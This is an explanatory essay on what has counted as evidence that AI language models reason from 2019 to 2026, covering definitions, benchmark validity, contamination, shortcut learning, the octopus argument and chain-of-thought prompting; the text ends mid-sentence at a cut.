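# What has counted as evidence that AI systems reason, 2019 to 2026

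## What does it mean to say that a machine reasons, and what could show it?

Reasoning, in the ordinary sense, is drawing conclusions from what one already knows. The survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026) starts from roughly that definition. It separates formal reasoning (rule-governed work with symbols, as in logic, mathematics and code) from informal everyday judgement, and both from reasoning that depends on acting in the physical world. Since about 2019 researchers have disagreed over whether AI systems do any of this, and the argument has lasted in large part because they have also disagreed over what would show it.

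The systems in question are mostly language models. A language model is a neural network, a web of simple processing units with adjustable connections, and its developers train it to predict the next piece of text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes this training. In pre-training, the network works through billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the connections when the network makes mistakes. Further training then rewards answers that people prefer or, in mathematics and programming, answers that a program can check. To write a reply, the finished model predicts one token (a word or part of a word), adds it to the text so far, and predicts again.

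A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long stretch of intermediate text, called a chain of thought, before it answers. OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, was the first. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates the difference with a riddle about something that is dark in the morning, lives up high until it is ground, and sits dry until it drowns. In the report's examples, which are adapted from real answers, a model without a chain of thought answered "sugar cube" and gave a line-by-line justification. A reasoning model's chain of thought covered a pencil, coffee beans and a candle before the model answered "coffee bean", which is correct. Some of its written reasoning is weaker than its answer. It placed the beans on a high shelf, though the riddle more likely refers to the hillsides where coffee grows, and it stated that a candle gets ground down as it burns.

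Researchers use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, to compare models. GSM8K, a widely used benchmark from 2021, consists of grade-school math word problems. A model earns the point for a problem if its final number matches the answer key, regardless of how it reached that number.

Developers chose the name "reasoning model", and the name is not evidence that the models reason. McDermott (1976), in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, criticised colleagues who labelled parts of their programs UNDERSTAND or GOAL. He called such labels "wishful mnemonics", because a researcher who names a program's main loop UNDERSTAND has assumed what needed to be shown. He suggested renaming the loop G0034 and seeing whether anyone still believed that it implemented some part of understanding. Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, extended the warning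 to benchmarks, which researchers name after the skills they hope to test. After machines beat the human score on tests with names like "General Language Understanding Evaluation", headlines announced that computers had outperformed people at understanding language.

McDermott's warning puts the burden of proof on whoever chose the label, and they can't meet it without first saying what G0034 would have to do to count as understanding. G0034 may still understand, because a wishful label doesn't show that the ability is missing.

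### Two families of definition

One family of definitions is based on results. Under these definitions, a system reasons if it reliably reaches right conclusions on new problems that take several steps. "Reliably" excludes lucky guesses, "new" excludes recall, and "several steps" excludes looking up a single fact. Kempt and Lavie (2026) defend a version of this in *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!*. They write that reasoning as an ability to solve problems "can, in fact, be purely behavioral". On their account, a system reasons if it imitates a person thinking aloud, learns from what it has written and corrects itself, whether or not it understands anything. They concede that such reasoning is brittle and lacks common sense, and that one wrong step can spoil everything after it. But they reply that people also get through most of life on habits and rules of thumb whose principles they never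 grasped.

Outcome-based definitions of reasoning tend to include some conditions on process, and even this one does. Kempt and Lavie require that the system solve problems through its "own intellectual capacity", which would presumably exclude a machine that looks up answers in a giant book. They also rely on self-correction, which is part of how a system reaches its answer.

In the other family of definitions, a system reasons only if it reaches its conclusions in a certain way. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, May 2026), a guide for researchers, defines reasoning as a search for a chain of intermediate concepts that links question to answer. In the formal version, the system starts from an input x and produces a state s₁ = f₁(x), then s₂ = f₂(s₁), and so on, until the first step k at which a stopping condition H(x, sₖ) holds. The system chooses each operation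 f based on the previous state, and the number of steps k depends on the problem. By this definition, a system that always applies the same three operations in the same order does not reason, however good its answers are.

The guide distinguishes reasoning from memorisation, which is near-exact retrieval of text, and from what it calls comprehension, which is learned association between words. Naming the fallacy of arguing from a lack of evidence takes only memory of the term "appeal to ignorance". By contrast, an item from LogiQA, a benchmark of logic questions, describes a study which found that a special programme for children aged three to five helps them later at school. Someone concludes that the same programme would help all children, and the task is to pick the option that exposes the flaw. The right option is that many children in the study had already received other schooling, unknown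 to the investigators. A person has to try each option against the argument, but the item cannot show whether a particular model had to do so.

Another argument comes from the architecture of language models. Most are transformers, which pass the input through a fixed number of layers and so perform a fixed number of sequential steps for each token. Search needs more steps on harder problems. A model can get around this limit by writing down a partial result, reading it back and continuing. Nwadike and colleagues cite a theorem by William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal that an idealised transformer allowed to write t(n) tokens on an input of length n can simulate any t(n)-step computation by a Turing machine, the standard abstract model of a computer. Their guide therefore directs evaluators to check that each written step is correct and that the answer depends on those steps.

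The theorem concerns what such a network could do and doesn't establish what trained models actually do. The formal condition alone is also easy to meet, since the guide's examples of search include finding a file on a computer.

Højer (2025), in *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, also starts from process but reaches a different conclusion. Højer summarizes most definitions of reasoning as thinking about something logically and systematically, and argues that what transformers compute does not fit this description. A language model is in effect a Markov kernel, a function that takes the current stretch of text and returns a probability for every possible next token. Training moves those probabilities towards the regularities of the training text, but does not enforce any rule of logic. On this view, writing out steps changes little, because the model applies the same function for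 each token.

How logical a model appears is then a matter of degree, and Højer proposes two quantities to describe it. One, ε, bounds how far the model's probabilities shift when someone rewords a problem without changing its logic. The other, δ, measures how far the model falls short of certainty about a conclusion that follows by a rule such as modus ponens (from "if A then B" and "A", infer "B"). Both would be zero for a perfectly logical system. Højer would replace the word "reasoning" with "inference", which has a settled meaning in statistics.

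Any program on a computer with finite memory fits the Markov description, even one that only checks proofs, so fitting it cannot rule out logic. Højer's case depends instead on the claim that ε and δ are well above zero in practice, which only experiments can settle.

A single result can satisfy the outcome definition in most respects and leave the process definition unsettled. In May 2026 a general-purpose reasoning model from OpenAI solved the unit distance problem, a famous question about how many pairs among n points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. By the outcome definition, this is about as strong as a single result can be, because the problem was new, it took many steps, and the answer was right. Only reliability remains to be shown. Whether the model reasoned by the process definition is still an open question. Two researchers interviewed in Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning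 Right for the Wrong Reasons?* agree that the proof is correct but disagree about how the model produced it. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI said that "the model is reasoning like a human would". Subbarao Kambhampati, who studies AI planning at Arizona State University, was delighted by the proof but kept to his hypothesis that such models perform "approximate retrieval", something between pattern matching and reasoning and closer to pattern matching.

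Under the process definition, reasoning can also lead to a wrong answer. A pupil who carries out long division properly but miscopies one digit has still reasoned.

### Evidence as a ratio

Whichever definition one prefers, a result supports the claim that a system reasons only so far as the result is likelier if the claim is true than if it is false. Statisticians express this as a likelihood ratio:

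P(result if the system reasons) / P(result if it does not)

A result with a ratio of 1 is worthless as evidence. Suppose a system that reasons would pass a test with probability 0.95, and a system that relies on shortcuts would pass with probability 0.60. The ratio for a pass is then 0.95/0.60, or about 1.6. If the designers add a control, such as rewriting the questions so that the known shortcuts stop working, and this cuts the 0.60 to 0.10, the ratio rises to 9.5. A pass is then six times as strong as evidence, even if the model's score hasn't changed.

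To update a belief, one multiplies the prior odds by the ratio. A sceptic who put the chance that the machine reasons at 5 per cent (odds of 1 to 19) should move to about 8 per cent after the plain test and 33 per cent after the controlled one. Someone who began at 50 per cent should move to about 61 per cent after the plain test and 90 per cent after the controlled one. Two people can therefore accept the same result, update correctly and still disagree.

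Adding more tests adds little evidence if a model can pass them all with the same shortcut. Five plain tests with a likelihood ratio of 1.6 each would have a combined ratio of about 10 if they were independent, but the combined ratio stays near 1.6 if they share a shortcut.

Much of the disagreement is over how well a system could do without reasoning. This has to be estimated, because there is no established figure.

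### Why a score can mislead

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is named after. Solving GSM8K problems, for example, takes reading comprehension and arithmetic as well as logic, so a model whose logic is sound can still lose points for multiplying incorrectly. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) judged GSM8K a generally valid test of grade-school mathematics, but wanted more clarity when people extend the result to "logical reasoning".

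The review covered 445 benchmarks from leading academic conferences, 18.5 per cent of them on reasoning. Most defined what they measured, but 47.8 per cent of those definitions were contested. Only 53.4 per cent of the articles gave any evidence of construct validity, and 16.0 per cent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The problem has continued since the review. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) reports that models with strong benchmark scores had difficulty with tasks in invented languages, and gives the benchmarks' weak construct validity as the more likely explanation.

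Contamination is the presence of test items, or close copies of them, in a model's training data. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested for it by giving models only the first 60 per cent of each problem in MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style questions. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small open model, reproduced the missing text exactly in 54.6 per cent of cases and answered 53.6 per cent of the problems correctly. For Llama3.1-8B, a model of similar size, the figures were 3.8 and 2.4 per cent. On a newer set of problems, the Qwen model's figures fell to 0.0 and 2.0 per cent. Reasoning cannot reliably answer a question whose ending is missing, so memory is the natural explanation.

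There is also a milder form. Nwadike and colleagues point out that a model that has seen ten thousand problems of the GSM8K type can treat the next one as routine, even though that exact problem is new to it, while a model that has seen only three may have to work out the fourth.

A shortcut is a surface pattern that lets a model answer correctly without the ability being tested. Unlike a memorised answer, it works on items the model has never seen. One example in the guide comes from CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice benchmark. The question is where Sammy might go if he wants to go where the people are. The options include a race track, the desert and "populated areas", and a model can pick the right one just by associating "people" with "populated".

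Contamination and shortcuts raise the denominator of the ratio, while the gap between performance and competence affects the numerator. Performance is what a system does on a given occasion, and competence is its underlying ability, which other limits can hide. For example, some benchmarks require answers in a strict machine-readable format, so a model that solves the problem but misplaces a bracket scores zero. On the controlled test above, a failure would normally divide the odds that a system reasons by 18, because a system that reasons would fail 5% of the time and one that doesn't would fail 90% of the time. If the format raises the first figure to 50%, the same failure reduces the odds by slightly less than half. The distinction can be used to excuse any failure, but such an excuse is credible when someone removes the alleged obstacle and the model then succeeds.

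### Five kinds of evidence

Researchers have looked for favourable ratios in five places.

- **Test scores** are the cheapest evidence to collect and the most exposed to contamination and shortcuts.
- **Written-out steps** seem to put the process itself on view, provided that the chain of thought reflects the computation behind the answer, which researchers dispute.
- **Altered and unfamiliar problems** attack the denominator, either by changing details of a known problem that should not matter or by using problems that differ systematically from the training data.
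- **The inner workings of networks** bear directly on the process definition, because researchers can look for circuits, connected components that together carry out an identifiable computation, and can interfere with them to see whether the answer changes.
- **New results in mathematics** have an advantage that no exam can match, since a model cannot have memorised a proof that nobody had written, although it may still have retrieved the ideas that went into one.

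## Why did high test scores stop being enough?

In 2019 the usual evidence that a machine understood language, or reasoned with it, was a test score close to a human's. The leading test was GLUE (General Language Understanding Evaluation), a set of nine tasks such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) describes how GLUE's creators presented it as a test of general-purpose understanding, and how researchers came to treat it as a general marker of progress.

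Scores on GLUE climbed quickly. OpenAI's first GPT model reached 72.8 and Google's BERT 80.2. (BERT is a language model trained to fill in missing words, which researchers then train further on examples of a chosen task.) By early July 2019 the best system scored 88.4, while people without special training scored 87.1. Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2019), in *SuperGLUE*, concluded that GLUE left too little room for improvement and replaced it with eight harder tasks. Their best version of BERT scored 71.5 and people scored 89.8. The researchers expected this gap to be hard to close, but Microsoft's DeBERTa passed the human score in January 2021, with 90.3.

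The GLUE results had already given reason for caution about high scores. The benchmark included an extra set of sentence pairs that experts wrote to isolate particular constructions, such as double negation. The best systems scored 0.42 on these pairs, measured as a correlation, compared with 0.80 for people, and they did no better than guessing on some constructions.

Winograd schemas looked harder to game. A schema is a pair of sentences that differ by a word or two, which changes what a pronoun refers to. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large", "it" refers to the trophy. With "small" in place of "large", "it" refers to the suitcase. The computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed the test in 2010 as an improvement on the Turing test. Examiners use only one sentence from each pair, picked at random, so a rule such as "choose the nearest noun" is right only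 half the time.

*The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) is a history of the test by people who built it and, in Kocijan's case, helped to beat it. At a contest in 2016, no system did much better than chance. Kocijan's system reached 72.5 per cent in May 2019, and RoBERTa, a more thoroughly trained relative of BERT, reached 90.1 per cent that November. *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023) calls RoBERTa's accuracy human-like. RoBERTa had extra training on WinoGrande, a new collection of more than 43,000 similar sentences whose makers had filtered out items with answers that could be guessed from word associations. On WinoGrande, the best system got 79.1 per cent in 2019, against 94 per cent for people. GPT-4 got 87.5 per cent in 2023.

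*From 'F' to 'A' on the N.Y. Regents Science Exams* (2019) reported that Aristo, a system from the Allen Institute for AI, scored more than 90 per cent on New York's grade 8 science exam and more than 83 per cent on the grade 12 exam. Three years earlier, the best system had scored 59.3 per cent on a grade 8 test. The new figures covered only multiple-choice questions without diagrams.

Reading these scores as evidence of understanding assumes that a machine must pass a test the way a person does. Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist, objected to this assumption in a February 2011 email to one of the makers of the Winograd test. He expected the challenge to attract "ultra-clever brute-force techniques" that would solve the puzzle without addressing understanding. Ed Hovy, another researcher, guessed that a smart graduate student with the right resources could solve it, and Kocijan was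 a graduate student.

### Right answers from the wrong cues

In 2019 two studies showed how a system could get a near-human score without the ability that the test was named after. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, examined natural language inference, the task of deciding whether a second sentence must be true if the first one is. Consider this pair:

- The judge was paid by the actor.
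- The actor paid the judge.

The second sentence follows. A reader sees this by working out who handed money to whom. A program could get the same answer by checking that every word of the second sentence also appears in the first. Now swap the two people in the first sentence:

- The actor was paid by the judge.
- The actor paid the judge.

In the swapped pair, the payment goes in the opposite direction, so the second sentence doesn't follow from the first. The word-checking program still marks it as following, because "the", "actor", "paid" and "judge" all appear in the first sentence. Of the two pairs, only the swapped one can be used to distinguish a reader from a word-checker.

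MNLI, the standard training set for this task, contains few examples that would teach a network the difference. McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 training pairs in which the word-matching rule gives the right answer and 261 in which it gives the wrong one. A network that relied on the rule would be right on 89 per cent of these pairs.

They therefore built HANS, a set of 30,000 sentence pairs in which the rule gives the wrong answer half the time. HANS also covers two narrower versions of the rule. Under one, a sentence implies any unbroken run of its words, so "The doctor near the actor danced" would imply "The actor danced". Under the other, a sentence implies any complete clause it contains, so "If the artist slept, the actor ran" would imply "The artist slept". BERT scored 84 per cent on the ordinary MNLI test. On HANS, where guessing gives 50 per cent, it scored as follows.

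| Rule | Pairs where the rule is right | Pairs where the rule is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| All the words appear | 95% | 16% |
| Unbroken run of words | 99% | 4% |
| Complete clause | 98% | 16% |

BERT averaged about 55 per cent, but it answered "follows" almost every time and was never right on swapped passives like the one above. Online workers also found HANS hard, averaging 76 per cent. But they did about equally well whichever answer was correct, so word matching is unlikely to explain their mistakes.

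BERT may still have been capable of the task. When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 HANS-style pairs to the training set, its accuracy on HANS rose to almost 100 per cent and its MNLI score stayed the same. They then left some sentence types out of the added pairs to test whether BERT could generalise to them, and sometimes it could. But it scored zero on passives where the second sentence follows from the first, probably because the second sentence didn't follow in any of the passives in the added pairs. BERT had apparently replaced one shortcut with another. In 2020 Lifu Tu and colleagues found that pre-trained models could do better on such tests by generalising from the few counterexamples in ordinary training data. When those examples were scarce, the pre-trained models did as badly as models trained from scratch on the task.

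Niven and Kao (2019), in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, studied a test closer to reasoning in the everyday sense. Each item gives a claim and a reason, and the model must choose which of two further premises connects them. In one item, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason is that people can choose not to use it. The right premise is that other search engines don't redirect to Google, and the wrong one is that they all do. BERT's best run scored 77 per cent, three points below the average for untrained people. This surprised Niven and Kao, because the items require background knowledge that they don't supply, such as how search engines relate to monopoly.

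The researchers removed the claim and the reason from every item, leaving two premises and no argument to connect them to. BERT still chose the right premise 71 per cent of the time, because the wording of the premises was correlated with the answer. In 64 per cent of items, only one of the two premises contained the word "not", and that premise was the right one in 61 per cent of those items. Other common words were similarly predictive.

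Niven and Kao then added a copy of every item with the claim negated, which made the other premise correct. Each cue word now appeared equally often with the right and wrong answers. BERT's accuracy fell to 53 per cent in its best run and to 50 per cent, which is chance, in its typical run.

On the original version of the test, looking at the words alone was nearly enough to match an untrained person. The test's makers had come close to finding this themselves. *The Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task* (2017) describes adding similar reversed arguments to the training data, after which the networks did no better than guessing. The paper concluded that nobody could solve the task just by looking at the words.

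Niven and Kao concluded that BERT had "learned nothing about argument comprehension". That is fair for BERT trained on this dataset, which had only 1,210 training examples, but we can infer little from it about later models. Their method is still useful for later models because it measures how well a system can do without the ability in question. If a system can score 71 per cent from the premises alone, a score of 77 per cent is about as likely from a system that lacks the ability as from one that has it.

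Winograd schemas also turned out to contain hints to their answers. In *AI's understanding and reasoning skills can't be assessed by current tests*, Ananya reports a 2021 experiment in which Yanai Elazar and colleagues altered Winograd sentences until they made no sense. RoBERTa still picked the "right" noun at least 60 per cent of the time, though a person would have had no basis for choosing. One likely source of such hints is word association. Text on the web mentions repaired roofs far more often than repaired trees, so a model can guess what "it" means in a sentence about getting "it" repaired after a tree fell on a roof. Kocijan and colleagues accept that solving the schemas in their own test is no substitute for common-sense reasoning, let alone intelligence.

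### The octopus

In 2020 the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller raised an objection that, unlike the shortcut objection, better test design could not answer. In *Climbing towards NLU* they distinguish form, the marks and sounds of a language, from meaning, which they define as the relation between those forms and what speakers use them to communicate. They argue that a language model trained only on text has no way to learn meaning, because its training data contains only form.

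"Climbing towards NLU" (2020) uses a story to argue that a system can't learn meaning from text alone. Two English speakers live on separate desert islands and send each other messages through an undersea cable. An octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands and knows no English, but it is so good at spotting patterns that it learns to predict how one islander will reply to the other. One day it cuts the cable and starts replying in that islander's place. It handles small talk well. When the remaining islander describes a new coconut catapult, the octopus sends the kind of praise that followed similar messages in the past, and the islander finds sense in it. Then a bear attacks, and the islander asks how to make a weapon from some sticks. The octopus can't give useful advice because it doesn't know what a bear or a stick is.

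The story includes a prediction that a system trained on text will fail when a message demands something new. Bender and Koller tried the bear message on GPT-2, a 2019 model, and got useless replies. Today's chatbots respond with sensible advice. A defender of the prediction can answer that the web is full of advice about bears, so the chatbots may be repeating what they were trained on. This is the contamination objection again, and it could be tested with a more unusual emergency.

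Bender and Koller's octopus argument rests on the principle that form alone gives no access to meaning, which doesn't depend on how any model performs. This makes it different in kind from the shortcut objection. Shortcuts make a system that lacks an ability more likely to pass a test of it, but a good control can correct for that. Bender and Koller set the probability that a text-only system understands at zero before any test is run, so no test result can raise it.

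One reply is that text is never pure form, because people write mostly about the world and patterns among words partly mirror patterns among things. In 2021 William Merrill and colleagues studied a mathematical version of this idea. They showed that a learner can work out which expressions mean the same from the assertions people make in text, if every expression keeps the same value wherever it appears. If values change with context, as they do for "I" and "here", there may be no program that can do this. The reply therefore refutes the claim that text could never be enough for any language, but it doesn't show that text is enough for English.

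*Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022), by Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill, instead rejects the definition of meaning, arguing that much of a word's meaning lies in its role among other concepts. Most people who use the word "quark", for example, have never knowingly encountered one. On this view, an octopus that knows how "coconut" relates to "palm", "eat" and "throw" already has part of the word's meaning. Experiments on language models cannot settle whether the missing part is essential, because that depends on what meaning is.

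The reply that matters most in practice is that the leading systems are no longer trained on form alone. Bender and Koller limited their claim to systems trained that way, and allowed that a system might learn some meaning from data that contain more, such as questions paired with correct answers. Developers now also train models on images and reward them for answers that pass a check. Whether this is enough for understanding is still open, but the original argument doesn't rule it out for these systems.

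Bender and Koller's argument is also more about understanding than reasoning. Someone told that all blickets are wugs and that this is a blicket can conclude that this is a wug without knowing what either word means. The octopus in their thought experiment could do the same. A reader can therefore accept their whole account of meaning and still believe that a text-only system reasons, at least formally.

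### How fast the later tests wore out

Test builders responded to high scores by writing harder exams. MMLU, from 2020, has some 16,000 multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, including anatomy and law. GPT-3 scored 43.9 per cent that year, compared with 25 per cent for random guessing. GPT-4 scored 86.4 per cent in March 2023, close to the test makers' estimate of 89.8 per cent for experts. BIG-Bench Hard, from 2022, collected 23 tasks on which earlier models had failed to beat the average human rater. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 93.1 per cent on it in June 2024.

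*The Ouroboros of Benchmarking* (Deveci and Ataman, 2025) examined 52 benchmarks that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had used to present their models. At least one model had passed 80 per cent on 27 of them. Of the 25 that remained, 15 dated from 2025 and eight from 2024. The other two tested video understanding. Developers also tended to stop reporting a benchmark once their models did well on it.

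A fixed threshold is a crude measure, since a test can keep separating models above 80 per cent. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, instead asked whether scores still separate the best models. They took the gap between the top score and the fifth, divided it by the expected sampling error of that gap to get a number R, and computed

S = exp(−R²)

S is close to 1 when the gap is too small to distinguish from noise. A benchmark counted as highly saturated if S was at least 0.7, and 29 of the 60 benchmarks met that threshold.

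That count depends heavily on how one estimates the noise. To stop very large tests from dominating, Akhtar and colleagues treated a test of n questions as if it had only √n. If the best model scores 90 per cent and the fifth 88 per cent on 1,000 questions, their rule gives an S of 0.94, which is very high saturation. Using all 1,000 questions gives 0.13, which is low. When they used the full number of questions for each test, the ranking of benchmarks changed little, but only 18.3 per cent of benchmarks stayed in the same category, so the ranking is more reliable than the count.

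The study lists BIG-Bench Hard as unsaturated, despite high scores like Claude's. Its formula measures the gap between the leading models, not how high they score, so a test that one model has nearly mastered can still count as unsaturated if the fifth-ranked model is well behind. The study also found that keeping the questions secret didn't slow saturation, though only four of its 60 benchmarks were private.

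Models may saturate a benchmark because they have mastered the task or because developers have optimised for the test. *Line Goes Up?* (Fodor, 2025) argues for the second explanation, citing Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Developers choose designs and training data that raise benchmark scores, and the scores become weaker evidence of anything else. One of the paper's examples is SciEval, a science benchmark that can generate fresh questions. GPT-4 scored 65 per cent on the published physics questions and 26 per cent on fresh ones.

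Fodor also points to GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions on which experts scored 65 per cent and non-experts with internet access scored 34 per cent. Language models did about as well on the hardest questions as on the easier ones, whereas the experts' lead over non-experts was larger on the hardest questions. Fodor suspects that the models use superficial tricks. The pattern suggests that models and people find different things difficult, but a system could differ from people in this way and still reason.

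The largest attempt to assess the benchmarks' construct validity, meaning whether they measure what they claim to measure, is the November 2025 review by Bean and colleagues. Its 29 reviewers found contested definitions, missing statistics and many design choices made for convenience. In 27.0 per cent of the benchmarks, at least some questions came from sources chosen because they were readily available, which can distort scores in ways that are easy to miss. For example, AIME, an American mathematics contest, doesn't allow calculators, so its setters choose numbers that are easy to work with. A model's AIME score is therefore a poor guide to how it handles awkward numbers. Fewer than 10 per cent of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 81.3 per cent relied at least partly on exact matches with an answer key.

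The review has weaknesses too. When two people assessed the same paper, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It also left out benchmarks that companies had released without peer review. But it gives benchmark builders sound advice, which is to reword the questions, hold some back, and check whether models fail for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested. McCoy, Niven and their colleagues did much of this to other people's finished tests, and the review recommends that builders do it in advance.

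By May 2026 the research group Epoch AI was ready to abandon the classic format for reasoning benchmarks. Its *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) describes that format as text-only tasks that are easy to grade and that human experts can do within hours. GPQA had followed the format and lasted unusually long, but it too was saturated. Epoch AI recommends giving up at least one of these features. Its staff tried using pictures. They laid out the parts of an IKEA kit and asked models which step of the manual first used each part, and the best models scored around 40 per cent. New benchmarks could also use much longer tasks, work that only a human judge can grade, or problems that no person has solved.

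### The case for keeping benchmarks

Running benchmarks takes little computing time. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks in about 1,050 hours of computing on high-end chips, or roughly 20 minutes for each pairing. Benchmarks also make models easier to compare, because every model faces the same questions and anyone with access can rerun them, although developers make comparison harder by each reporting a different selection. Epoch AI points out that benchmarks can also help explain why a model fails at a long practical task, because the cause may be poor reasoning, which a narrower test can check.

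The strongest defence of test scores is that they agree across benchmarks. Desai and colleagues found that models' rankings on tests of abilities such as reasoning, knowledge and comprehension tend to correlate, both for models released before October 2024 and for those released after. If success on each benchmark depended mostly on its own accidental cues, a model's rank on one would be a poor predictor of its rank on another. The scores therefore do provide information about a model's general capability.

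The same result is a problem for anyone who wants to measure reasoning in particular. Results on a good reasoning test should agree more with results on other reasoning tests than with results on knowledge tests, but often they didn't. Desai and colleagues also tried to predict which questions each model would get right, using either a single ability score shared by two benchmarks or a separate score for each. On an accuracy scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, separate scores improved the prediction by 0.016 for two reasoning benchmarks, but by only 0.011 for a reasoning benchmark paired with a knowledge benchmark. By this measure, a reasoning test had slightly more in common with a knowledge test than with another reasoning test.

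The most likely explanation is that a single general ability may drive most scores, whatever the test is called. Desai and colleagues did not correct for this. Reasoning could be a large or small part of that ability. Training on more text and reasoning better would both move a model up the table, and the table alone doesn't show which caused the rise.

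## Does writing out the steps show reasoning?

A benchmark score reflects only a model's final answers. From 2022, researchers found that they could get language models to write out steps before answering, and many took this text to show how the model reached its answer.

Much of the evidence comes from GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 grade-school word problems that Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) hired people to write for *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*. Each problem takes two to eight steps of basic arithmetic. A bright middle-school pupil should be able to solve them all, but the language models of the time couldn't. Cobbe and colleagues trained a model with 6 billion parameters (adjustable connections) on the problems. It solved 20.6 per cent when it wrote out a solution first and 5.2 per cent when it gave only the answer. They estimated, by an extrapolation they called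 naive, that a model trained this way would need 10¹⁶ parameters to solve 80 per cent, about 57,000 times as many as GPT-3 has.

Chain-of-thought prompting gets a model to write out steps without further training. Researchers often began a prompt, the text a user gives a model, with a few example questions and answers for the model to imitate. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) added a worked solution to each example. In one of their test problems, a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. The model answered 27 when its example gave only the answer. When the example also showed the arithmetic, the model wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and answered 9.

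When the prompt included eight examples with the steps written out, the GSM8K score of PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, rose from 17.9 to 56.9 per cent. GPT-3's score rose from 15.6 to 46.9 per cent. The benefit depended on model size and problem difficulty. Most models with fewer than 10 billion parameters did worse with steps, and PaLM gained nothing on problems that took a single operation.

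*Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, Gu and colleagues, 2022) showed that the worked examples were not essential. Adding the sentence "Let's think step by step" after the question raised the score of a version of GPT-3 from 17.7 to 78.7 per cent on MultiArith, another set of word problems, and from 10.4 to 40.7 per cent on GSM8K. Its score on CommonsenseQA fell from 68.8 to 64.6 per cent.

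Some of the gains that Kojima and colleagues reported came from how they asked for the answer rather than from the steps. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, the score rose from 12.7 to 54.8 per cent when the model wrote out steps, but it also rose to 54.3 per cent without steps when they changed only the words that asked for the answer. The same change raised the MultiArith score only to 22.7 per cent, so most of the improvement in arithmetic came from the steps.

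### Why people read the steps as reasoning

Wei and colleagues read 50 solutions in which LaMDA, another Google model, had reached the right answer to a GSM8K problem, and found faulty logic in only one or two. One faulty solution was to a problem in which 36 penguins are sunbathing, a third go swimming and another third go into a cave to eat. LaMDA worked out that each group had 12 penguins and then gave 12 as the number still sunbathing. That number is right, but LaMDA never subtracted the two groups from the 36.

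Convincing steps are weak evidence of reasoning by themselves, because a model trained on the web's many worked solutions could produce them whether or not it reasons. The rise in accuracy when a model writes out steps is harder to explain as imitation of style, and Wei and colleagues tested what caused it. LaMDA scored 6.5 per cent on GSM8K without steps and 14.3 per cent with them. It scored 6.4 per cent when it wrote a row of dots in place of the steps, which suggested that extra computing time was not the cause. It scored 6.1 per cent when it wrote the steps after the answer, so the steps weren't merely a reminder of relevant facts.

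The models could also apply a procedure to longer inputs than those in their examples. Given examples that joined the last letters of two-word names, PaLM did the same for four-word names 63 per cent of the time. Without written steps, it failed. To someone who thinks of reasoning as a process, this looked much more like reasoning than a multiple-choice score did. Kojima and colleagues called the models "reasoners" in their title. Wei and colleagues were more careful in their discussion than in their own title, and left open whether the network was "actually 'reasoning'".

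### From a prompt to a product

Developers then trained models to write steps unprompted. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) introduced o1, a model trained by reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a reward. The company reported that o1 learned to break hard steps into simpler ones, correct its mistakes and try another approach when one failed. On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics contest, o1 solved 74 per cent of problems with one attempt at each, compared with 12 per cent for OpenAI's earlier GPT-4o. Its accuracy rose steadily with more training and with more computing time per answer.

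By then, the best models scored so high on GSM8K that it no longer distinguished between them. Cobbe and colleagues had used their estimate of 10¹⁶ parameters to argue for finding better methods, and writing out the steps turned out to be one. The estimate had looked doubtful as early as 2022, when PaLM reached 74.4 per cent by writing many solutions to each problem and taking the most common answer.

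OpenAI wrote that its training "dramatically improves the model's ability to reason". Other developers then released similar products, and "large reasoning model" became the usual name for them. Scores had improved, but showing that the improvement came from reasoning also requires knowing what the written steps contribute.

### What steps add in theory

A transformer has a fixed number of layers, which limits it on tasks that have to be done in sequence. One such task is to track five cups in a row through a long list of rearrangements and say where each cup ends up. A person would apply the rearrangements one at a time. A transformer that answers at once has to combine the whole list within its layers, and complexity theorists believe that no fixed number of layers is enough for lists of every length. If the model can write down the order of the cups after each rearrangement, it only has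 to apply one rearrangement at a time.

In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) found that how much writing out steps adds to what a transformer can compute depends on how the number of written tokens grows with the length of the input.

| Tokens written before the answer | What an idealised transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems that circuits of a fixed depth can solve (the class TC⁰) |
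| About log n | At most, problems that need only a logarithmic amount of memory |
| About n | Anything a finite-state machine can do, including tracking the cups |
| A polynomial in n, such as n² | Exactly the problems that a Turing machine can solve in polynomial time |

In general, if t(n) is the number of written tokens, then

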